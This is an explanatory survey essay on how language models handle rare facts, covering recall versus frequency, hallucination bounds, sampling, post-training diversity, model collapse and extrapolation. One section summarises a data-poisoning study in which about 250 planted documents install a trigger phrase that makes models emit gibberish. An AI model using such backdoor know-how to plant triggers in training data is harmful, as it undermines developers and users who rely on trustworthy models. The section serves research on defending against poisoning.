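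Memorisation clearly did harm in an experiment reported in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026). They trained small models for a million steps on sentences from an invented grammar, in which a model using only the rules needs about 20.9 bits to encode each sentence. Early in training, the number of bits per sentence fell towards that figure for both training sentences and new ones. In the two larger models, it then dropped below 20.9 for training sentences, which is possible only through memorisation, and rose for new sentences. The smallest model stayed close to 20.9 bits on both. However, every sentence followed the same rules and none belonged to a rare kind, so memorising one could not help with any other.

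## How many occurrences a language model needs

Suppose a fact about okapis occurs in 100 of a million training documents. If the corpus grows to ten million documents and the fact still occurs in 100, its count stays the same but its share falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. It isn't obvious which of the two, count or share, determines whether the model can still recall the fact when training ends.

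Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, give the argument that a fact's share of the corpus matters. The expected gradient from a rare fact is proportional to its frequency, and updates from common text often overwrite what the model has learned from it. But if the corpus is ten times larger and the number of occurrences and the batch size stay the same, the fact's average contribution per step is a tenth as large and there are ten times as many steps, so to a first approximation its total contribution is the same. The typical gap between occurrences grows from 10,000 documents to 100,000. The share should therefore matter mainly if the model forgets the fact during these gaps, as small models did with the invented tasks of Huang and colleagues.

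### Recall and frequency

Kandpal and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant documents in the training data. According to *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025), accuracy was much lower on questions about rarely mentioned names, and larger models trained on the same amount of data did better on those questions.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model's recall of a fact improves with each additional occurrence in the training data in *From Data to Knowledge*. They trained eight models with about 170 to 430 million parameters on roughly five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted an occurrence of a fact, such as Kampala being the capital of Uganda, whenever both names appeared in the same sentence. To test a model, they turned each possible answer into a statement and checked which statement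 the model gave the highest probability.

The models were right on 26–33% of the facts that occurred fewer than 1,024 times and on 79–89% of the others. Christoph and colleagues also fitted the curve 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α to the chance of a right answer after x occurrences, where α measures how efficiently a model learns facts. The table shows the curve for the least and most efficient of the eight models.

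| Occurrences | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-2 (α = 0.084) | 12% | 17% | 28% | 40% | 51% |
| Larger Llama (α = 0.120) | 12% | 19% | 34% | 49% | 62% |

The curve has no threshold above which a fact is known. Beyond the first occurrence, each tenfold increase in occurrences adds 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy. The 12% accuracy at zero occurrences probably reflects good guesses and facts that the counting method missed. The curve is too low for common facts. It gives the larger Llama model only 78% even at 100,000 occurrences, but that model was right on 85% of the facts with 1,024 or more.

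In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) counted more carefully by labelling the people, places and things mentioned in the English Wikipedia. They included indirect mentions such as "the team" and distinguished, for example, Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team. They trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on this text. The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than views of the subject's Wikipedia page did. Accuracy reached 66% on questions about frequent subject-answer pairs but only 7.4% overall, because most questions concerned rare facts.

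The two studies differ on which facts a larger model helps with. Christoph and colleagues found that the larger model of each type did 2 to 4 points better on facts with fewer than 1,024 occurrences, with no consistent gain on common facts. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with facts in at least 100 passages and made little difference to rarer ones. Part of the disagreement comes from their different cutoffs, since a fact with 500 occurrences counts as rare in the first study and frequent in the second. The tests also differed, as Christoph and colleagues' models only had to rank the right answer above the alternatives, which a model may be able to do well before it can produce that answer itself.

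### Learning and forgetting during pretraining

A model can also lose a fact it has learned. Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on facts that had occurred since the previous test. They counted a fact as learned if the model's answer had changed from wrong to right, and as forgotten if it had changed from right to wrong. In total, the model learned about 8% of the facts with 1 to 10 occurrences and forgot about 5% of those with more than 1,000.

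Facts that occurred more often in training were more likely to be learned and also more likely to be forgotten. Some of the extra forgetting is unavoidable, because a model can only forget facts it has learned. A wrong answer doesn't prove the fact has disappeared from the parameters, since a small change in probabilities can move the right answer from first place to second.

The wording of the occurrences may matter too. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer, instead of using wording such as "he" or "the 47th president". The model may therefore learn very little from some of the thousand occurrences of a common fact. This is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether the wording is the cause by replacing indirect mentions with names.

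### The same count in a larger corpus

Algayres and colleagues compared words that occur equally often in training but make up different shares of the training text. They tested eight types of model, training each once on 10 million words and once on 100 million while keeping model size roughly constant. A word that occurs five times in each collection makes up a tenth as large a share of the larger one.

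One of their tests starts with two correct sentences, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", and swaps "cat" and "boat" to make two incorrect ones. The model should give the correct sentences a higher probability, and guessing would score 50%. Other tests use grammatical errors.

On words with the same low count, the models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on the smaller collection, even though each word made up a smaller share of the text. Share therefore did not decide the outcome. Average accuracy fell by 21 points from the most to the least frequent words in the smaller collection and by 16 points in the larger one. Algayres and colleagues suggest that more text teaches a model to use context better, which would let it learn more from each occurrence of a rare word. Both collections were small and contained a lot of transcribed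 speech, so the effect may differ in a corpus of trillions of words.

Accuracy was above chance even for words that occurred once, but the models had not learned everything they could have from the training text. When the researchers placed a training sentence containing the rare word before the test sentence, accuracy on the word-meaning test rose by about 5 points for words with fewer than eight occurrences.

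### False answers and the singleton rate

A language model may invent an answer when asked for a fact it hasn't learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that the rate of such errors after pretraining should be at least roughly the *singleton rate*, the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by the number of training examples.

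Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements about birthdays. Forty famous people appear in 20 statements each, and 200 other people appear in one each, so the singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. Removing one statement at random would have a 20% chance of removing a person from the data altogether. By similar reasoning, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

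A model that has memorised all 240 birthdays can still only guess a new person's, and a random guess is wrong 364 times in 365. If it always gives a date, its error rate is about 20%. These errors are on people who never appear in the data, and the singletons are used only to estimate how common such people are. The result doesn't imply that a model fails on facts that appear once in its training data.

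Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N the number of training examples and E the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, which leaves about 19% before subtracting δ. With 100,000 examples the third term alone is 33 points, so the formula gives no useful limit.

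The proof uses the model as a classifier of true and false statements. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, which is 1/364 here. Half of the test statements are true and half are random errors. For a new person, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each date 1/365, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one. New people make up 20% of the true statements, so the classifier gets 10% of all the test statements wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice this figure, which gives 20% again.

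The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. δ compares the total probability that a model assigns to the answers above the 1/E threshold with how often those answers occur in the training distribution. If a model output "I don't know" for every new person in the example, where the training text would give a date, it would make no errors, but δ would be 0.2 and the limit would vanish. δ equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. That slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so pretraining tends to keep δ small.

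### Assumptions and replies

The theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for nationalities, which a model can often guess from a name. The theorem also assumes that the training data contains no errors, that there is only one way to state each fact, and that users ask each question as often as it appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. That seems right when the data contains errors, but the error rate could be lower if users mostly ask about well-known people.

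The theorem extends an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not allow for questions or for "I don't know" as an answer. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in simulations that false statements rose roughly in line with the singleton rate. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, halved the false statements in some cases but increased miscalibration. The theorem predicts this trade-off, though the simulations were built to study it.

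OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Other researchers have argued that they are inevitable, and the earlier paper's title suggests the same. Later training can teach a model to decline, though it then loses calibration in the theorem's sense. But most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to reward guessing.

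*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the *Nature* version) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. With one point for a right answer and a stated penalty of three points for a wrong one, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

### A trigger learned from 250 documents

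The evidence that the number of occurrences matters more than their share of the training data is stronger for deliberately planted text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

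The trigger did not work with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model with the usual amount of data and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the trigger required a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many planted documents as the smallest.

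Larger models often learn from fewer examples, so their size could have made up for the smaller share of planted documents. To separate the effects of size and share, Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. The number of planted documents still determined the result. They found the same when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to give a different response, with planted shares from 0.1% to 5%.

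However, Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents in the main experiment. The results would look the same if the minimum were 120 for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. The experiment rules out that the minimum grows in proportion to the data, but not that it grows slowly.

Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the response in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model also needed more planted documents when many of them shared a batch, so Souly and colleagues suggested that the number of separate training steps matters as well as the number of documents.

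### Why a rare fact may be harder to learn

The document count for a trigger that works after 250 documents isn't directly comparable to the occurrence count for a fact that a model still gets wrong half the time after 100 occurrences. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, as many as 21,000 sentences of 20 tokens each. Any gibberish also counted as a success for the trigger, whereas a question about a birthday has only one right answer.

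Another possible reason is competition from similar text. If a trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, that text doesn't train the model to continue normally after it. But a sentence about one person's birthday has almost the same wording as sentences about thousands of other people, and each of those makes a different date more likely after "was born on". The model has to connect the date to one particular name, which several people may share. In the earlier case of ten training examples, the trigger resembles the odd example that had its own parameter, and the birthday resembles the one that shared a parameter with the other nine.

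This explanation is a hypothesis. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of ordinary text but not how closely it resembled the trigger. If competition is the reason, enlarging the corpus without adding occurrences should hurt recall of a birthday more than it weakens a trigger, because the number of competing birthdays grows with the corpus. The results of Algayres and colleagues don't settle whether competition is the reason, because a rare word differs from a birthday. It has a distinctive spelling, and a larger corpus can help a model work out its meaning from context, but more text about other people doesn't reveal someone's birthday. A direct test would add invented facts to corpora of different sizes, repeating each fact the same number of times, and vary how many similar facts surround them.

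## How sampling and training on generated data lose rare outputs

Even if a model has learned exactly how often "okapi" follows a certain phrase, its users may almost never see the word, because the output also depends on how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities and on any training after pretraining. Much of the blandness that people blame on the loss function comes from these later stages.

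### Temperature and truncated sampling

A language model computes a score zᵢ for every token, and the sampler picks token i with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, these are the probabilities the model learned. Any other temperature raises each learned probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one token has a probability of 1% and the only alternative has 99%, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the rare token's probability to 0.01²/(0.01² + 0.99²), or about 0.01%. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most probable token approaches 1, while temperatures above 1 make rare tokens more likely.

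The loss can be much greater when there are many rare words. In the last column of the table, one common word has a probability of 50% and 500 rare words have 0.1% each.

| Temperature | One rare continuation | 500 rare words together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

*Truncated sampling* removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, the 1% continuation can never appear, although it is in the support of the model's learned distribution.

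Developers accept this because unlikely tokens include many mistakes. If every token had a 1% chance of being a serious error, only 13% of 200-token answers would have no serious errors. Minimising forward KL tends to leave some probability on nonsense, and truncation removes that nonsense along with valid words that are equally improbable.

### Raters who prefer typical text

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. *Preference training* follows, using judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns to predict these judgements and supplies a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the judgements directly.

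Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this narrows a model's outputs because people prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they found that raters tended to rate an answer as more helpful when a base model gave it a higher probability than the other.

To see what follows, let p(y) be the base model's probability for answer y, u(y) the answer's real usefulness and α the strength of the raters' bias. The reward is then u(y) + α log p(y). Preference training commonly maximises the average reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence from the base model, a penalty for moving away from it. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

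p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor varies, and it acts like a temperature of 1/(1 + α/β). If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, so an answer with a probability of 1% against another's 99% again falls to 0.01%. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. The amount of narrowing depends on β, which the developer chooses.

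### Where the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the losses stage by stage in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. For every prompt in 15 tasks, they generated 16 answers and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average difference as a share of the base model's.

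| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Preference training reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct version but by only 4 in the Think version, because Think had already lost most of its variety. Think's fine-tuning data consisted of reasoning written by only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety when it trained on answers from more sources. The data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the method. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning instead preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

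Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall in variety remained on a set of short programming tasks, compared with 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. In creative writing, variety fell by 63%, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

*Verbalized Sampling* repeats a common view that cross-entropy itself limits variety during fine-tuning. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give good reasons to doubt this. They measure variety by the probability C that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and prove that

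|C(model) − C(data)| ≤ √KL(data‖model)

If the excess loss is 0.01 nats per answer, the two matching probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. In experiments with three opinion surveys, three of four small models repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents did. After fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models initially gave more varied answers than people did, and fine-tuning reduced that variety towards the human level. Fine-tuning on varied data can therefore restore the variety that fine-tuning on narrow data removes.

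Preference training also leaves much of the variety recoverable. When a user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke, a model that keeps returning the same joke has to list others. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this kind of prompt increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same gap between what models can describe and what they sample, and traces it to post-training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the loss of variety alone, but the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, which is a much weaker test than asking for a list.

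Different models may also converge on the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended question from each of 25 models, and found that a group of the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object to the study's comparison with answers to unrelated questions, because any two answers to the same question will share a good deal. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the convergence is real.

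### Fitting a model to its own output

Generated text ends up on the internet and in later training sets. Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose variety and accuracy, which is called *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024. According to Ott's summary of their findings in *Context Collapse* (2025), rare patterns fade early, while average performance still looks stable. Later the outputs become narrower and less accurate, and in extreme cases they turn into nonsense.

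The simplest case is a model that is just a normal distribution. In each round, a program draws n values from the current model and fits the next model to them, using their mean x̄ and their variance s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1). The variance can shrink over many rounds even though this estimate of it is correct on average.

A few runs with very large variances keep the average variance at its starting level, while in nearly all the others the variance shrinks towards zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. With n = 101 samples per round, a typical change is about 14%, and a rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 98% of the original variance. The logarithm of the factor therefore averages slightly below zero, at about −1/(n − 1), or −0.01. These logarithms add up over many rounds, so a typical variance after t rounds is the original one times e^(−t/(n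 − 1)), which leaves 37% after 100 rounds.

The rarest values disappear first. After those 100 rounds, the share of values more than one original standard deviation from the current mean has fallen from 32% to 10%, and the share more than three away has fallen from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.3 million. The mean also drifts, so the narrower distribution that remains may no longer be centred on the original mean.

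If a word such as "okapi" happens to be missing from a sample and a model fits that sample exactly, no later model trained only on the first model's output can recover the word. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the end of this process, in which a single outcome has all the probability.

They also point out that low temperatures and strict truncation remove rare cases from the generated text before the next model trains on it. For a normal distribution, sampling at temperature T multiplies the variance by T. A temperature of 0.9 therefore removes 10% of the variance per round, however large the sample, whereas the sampling error in the example removes about 1%.

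### Keeping the real data

These calculations assume that each model's output replaces all earlier data. If the generated data is added to the real data instead, each new batch is a smaller share of the total and can move the estimate less. Kazdan and colleagues worked out this case for the normal distribution in 2025. In the restatement by Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, the expected variance settles at

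sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)

times its original value. For n = 101 that is 98%, even after infinitely many rounds. Ott proves a similar result, that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or the old data stays in the training set.

Dohmatob and colleagues, however, reported in 2024 that a small language model could collapse when as little as 1% of its training data was generated. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. For Kazdan and colleagues, it means that the variance disappears, while for Dohmatob and colleagues it means that the model does worse than one trained on real data, which is a far easier condition to meet.

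The largest test of mixtures here is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The data consisted of original web text, web text that another model had rephrased, and textbooks that a model had written from scratch.

At the larger data sizes, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss on held-out text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and generated textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did worse. These results are strong evidence against the claim that any generated data does harm. One reason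 rephrased text did no harm may be that it keeps much of the content of real documents.

The experiment covered only one round of generation, so it can't show what happens after many. Its measure of performance was also average loss, which can improve while rare cases get worse. Kang and colleagues found that the generated text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text.

Keeping the real data also doesn't preserve rare outputs if people select the generated data badly. Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero when each round keeps only the generated values closest to some ideal. If each selected batch has the same mean as the accumulated data but half its variance, the total variance after t rounds is roughly proportional to 1/√t, and after 100 rounds it is about 11% of its starting value. Their example is a hospital that checks generated records against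 its own few patients and discards valid records of the kinds of patients it has never treated. Selecting the outputs that raters like best could have the same effect.

### Chess players whose mistakes cancel

Losing rare outputs helps when most of them are mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next move in chess games from Lichess. They limited the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third.

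At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, although another passage in the paper gives about 1450 for the weaker one. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The ratings come from 300 games per model against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

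Suppose that in some position every player picks the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5 and almost always near zero. Low temperature works like a majority vote among the players. At a temperature of 1, the model's average result equals the average of the players' results, so it can't beat the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for players who each supply an equal share of the moves in every position.

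This works only if the players' errors differ. If half of them make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, a model sampled at near-zero temperature makes that mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed for this reason, because stronger players' moves varied less in the positions the researchers could compare. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three models, and all three results would also fit a rating ceiling of about 1500 for models of this size.

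The improvement came largely from a few positions. According to Stockfish's evaluations of games by the weakest model, low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, with gains of more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time instead of 23%. Lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages.

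The result shows that a model trained to imitate people can outperform them, but it does so with moves that many of them already play. Low-temperature sampling would remove blunders, but it would also remove a brilliant move that only one player in fifty finds. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments offer no evidence that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning.

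## What networks predict outside the range of their data

The chess models outplayed the people they learned from, but on the kinds of positions common in their training games. The last step of the inference is about cases that the data doesn't cover, such as a 40 km airport ride when no recorded ride was longer than 3 km. Such cases are harder to identify than they seem because the usual definitions of "outside" conflict.

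### Four meanings of "outside"

The *convex hull* of a dataset is the smallest convex region that contains it. For points on a line, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The support is the set of inputs the distribution can produce, so it doesn't depend on which examples were sampled. An input can also be unlikely but possible, and an ordinary input can have a new correct answer.

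Suppose a taxi company's rides are all 1 to 3 km or 8 to 10 km long, except for one in a million that is 20 km. A training set of 1,000 rides ranges from 1.1 to 9.8 km.

| New ride | Outside the hull | Outside the support | Improbable | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | no | yes | yes | no |
| 9.9 km | yes | no | no | no |
| 20 km | yes | no | yes | no |
| 40 km | yes | yes | yes | no |
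| 2 km, after a price rise | no | no | no | yes |

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, note that the hull and support definitions are not completely compatible, and the first two rows show why. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the inputs come from a new distribution but the relation between input and answer stays the same. Most research on extrapolation assumes covariate shift. If the relation itself changes, as with the price rise, the old data don't indicate the new answer.

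What training can guarantee about a case depends on whether the case is improbable or impossible under the training distribution. If 1% of the pictures in a collection show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, those pictures lie within the support, so a flexible enough model at the exact minimum of the loss gets them right. But a model that gets only these pictures wrong has an error rate of 1%, which rises to 99% if such pictures come to make up 99% of new cases. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) proves something similar for one training objective. Where the support includes every case, the exact optimum allows perfect prediction after such a reversal, but solutions arbitrarily close to the optimum may not.

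### Why the hull is a poor test

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that when data has more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never lies in the convex hull of the training set. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions.

A box around the training data helps show why few new pictures fall inside the hull. On any one colour value, a new picture has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling above or below all of 1,000 training pictures. If the 3,072 values were independent, the chance of staying within the range on every one would be (999/1,001)^3,072, or about 0.2%. The hull fits inside the box, so it contains even fewer new pictures. This is only an illustration, because pixels in real photographs are correlated. Balestriero and colleagues cite a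 theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, new points start to fall inside the hull only when the number of examples reaches about 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

The share of real test images inside the hull also fell exponentially as the researchers considered more pixels. ResNet-18 turns each image into 512 numbers. When the researchers used 10 of those numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images lay in the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Yet such networks classify new photographs well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that good models extrapolate nearly all the time, and that whether an image lies in the hull does not predict accuracy.

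Almost every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training data, so checking for this can't separate easy cases from hard ones. An ordinary cat photograph and a screen of random dots both lie outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing the hull useless when the data has more dimensions than examples, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that if extrapolation means leaving the hull, even ordinary generalisation requires it when the data is complex enough. Distance from the hull is more informative. According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), CIFAR-10 test images fall outside the hull, but much closer to it than images with shuffled pixels do.

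Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the hull may also be computed in the wrong space. Villages on a curved coast road between two towns lie off the straight line joining the towns, so they are outside the towns' hull on the map even though they are between them along the road. He trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of an image classifier into a few, and to reconstruct the original 128 from those. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. In this smaller space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

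Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points appear to lie in the hull of others when they do not. They drew the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions, using eight standard methods. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but many appeared to in the drawings. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression at least kept the information the classifier needed, which makes it a better check than a drawing. Like Balestriero and colleagues, Bonnasse-Gahot rejects the hull as a predictor of accuracy, having found that closeness to training examples predicted it better, especially in better models.

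### Why the data cannot decide

Defining the range of the data as its support instead doesn't make the airport fare any easier to predict. A cubic curve fits the three ordinary rides as perfectly as the straight line does, and scaling its extra term can give any airport fare without changing the fit. Recording the fare for every distance from 1 to 3 km would rule out these cubic curves, but not a rule that equals 2x up to 3 km and does something else afterwards. Models with the same loss on the support can therefore differ without limit outside it, and the inductive bias determines which one training selects.

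This happens with trained networks too. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) started with one trained network and moved through its parameter space to three others, all with accuracy of at least 0.99 on the training distribution. The training inputs were pulses of a fixed size, which arrived with a probability of 0.3 at each step. When the researchers made the pulses weaker, two of the new networks lost accuracy before the original did. Stronger pulses harmed only one network, and rarer pulses harmed a different one first. (Long silences are strictly within the support, since an input has a 0.08% chance of receiving no pulse for 20 steps, but training includes very few of them.)

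Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, turn this kind of disagreement into a measure. Let 𝒫 be a class of language models and 𝒳 the set of prefixes, or opening stretches of text, that occurred in training. The *extrapolation uncertainty* at distance δ is

U(δ) = the largest value of TV(P(·|x′), Q(·|x′))

over all prefixes x′ within δ of 𝒳 and all pairs of models P and Q in 𝒫 that give identical predictions on 𝒳. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when two models give the same probabilities for the next token and 1 when they have no possible next token in common. Distance between prefixes might be the number of words that differ. U(0) is always zero, and U can only stay the same or rise as δ grows.

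For the same training text, U depends on which models 𝒫 contains. If 𝒫 contains every possible model, U jumps to 1 as soon as one word differs, because one model can continue the new prefix with "leaves" and another with "gravel". If 𝒫 contains only models whose predictions depend only on the last word, and every word in the vocabulary ends some training prefix, two models that agree on the training prefixes agree everywhere, so U is zero at any distance.

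An uncertainty of zero doesn't make the predictions right, since English depends on more than the last word. A class with a single model that always outputs the same word also has zero uncertainty. To reduce this uncertainty, Cen and colleagues propose randomly altering prefixes both in training and in use. They prove that the uncertainty vanishes if every new prefix, once altered, is indistinguishable from some altered training prefix. But the model then has to treat the two prefixes alike, which helps only if they should have the same continuation. Still, in most comparisons in their tests on small language models, inserting synonyms improved the text that the models wrote on unfamiliar kinds of material.

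The measure also counts every model in the class, although gradient descent reaches only some of them, so a theory that predicts what a trained network will do has to include the training.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, did this for networks built from *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a single input x, a two-layer network of this kind is

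f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

Each unit adds one bend to the graph, at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ, so the graph is a straight line beyond the outermost bend. The formula alone doesn't show how far out that bend lies.

The theorem shows that a network's predictions become increasingly linear along any direction v from the origin. From the point tv, a further step of size h in the same direction changes the prediction by an amount that approaches β·h as t grows, where β is a constant for that direction. The slope is within ε of β once t is of the order of 1/ε, so going ten times further out shrinks its deviation about tenfold. The proof covers infinitely wide networks with a particular random start and infinitely small training steps, known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation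 in the predictions almost immediately outside the range of the training data. Wu and colleagues later extended the linearity result to networks with any number of layers.

Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. The slope of the curve at x = 1 is 2, so a network that continues at that slope predicts 1 + 2(x − 1) for x > 1.

| x | True value | Continued edge slope | Error |
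|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81 |

A real network's prediction is slightly lower. If its last straight piece runs from x = 0.9 to x = 1, that piece has a slope of 1.9 and the prediction at x = 3 is 4.8. The network's curve continues smoothly past the data and falls further and further below the true one, unlike the fitted curves Howard describes, which shoot off in wild directions.

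More examples from the same range don't fix a network's predictions outside it. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, September 2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with 12 ReLU units. Going from 5 examples to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the network placed its bends better, but the network still had no way to bend outside the range.

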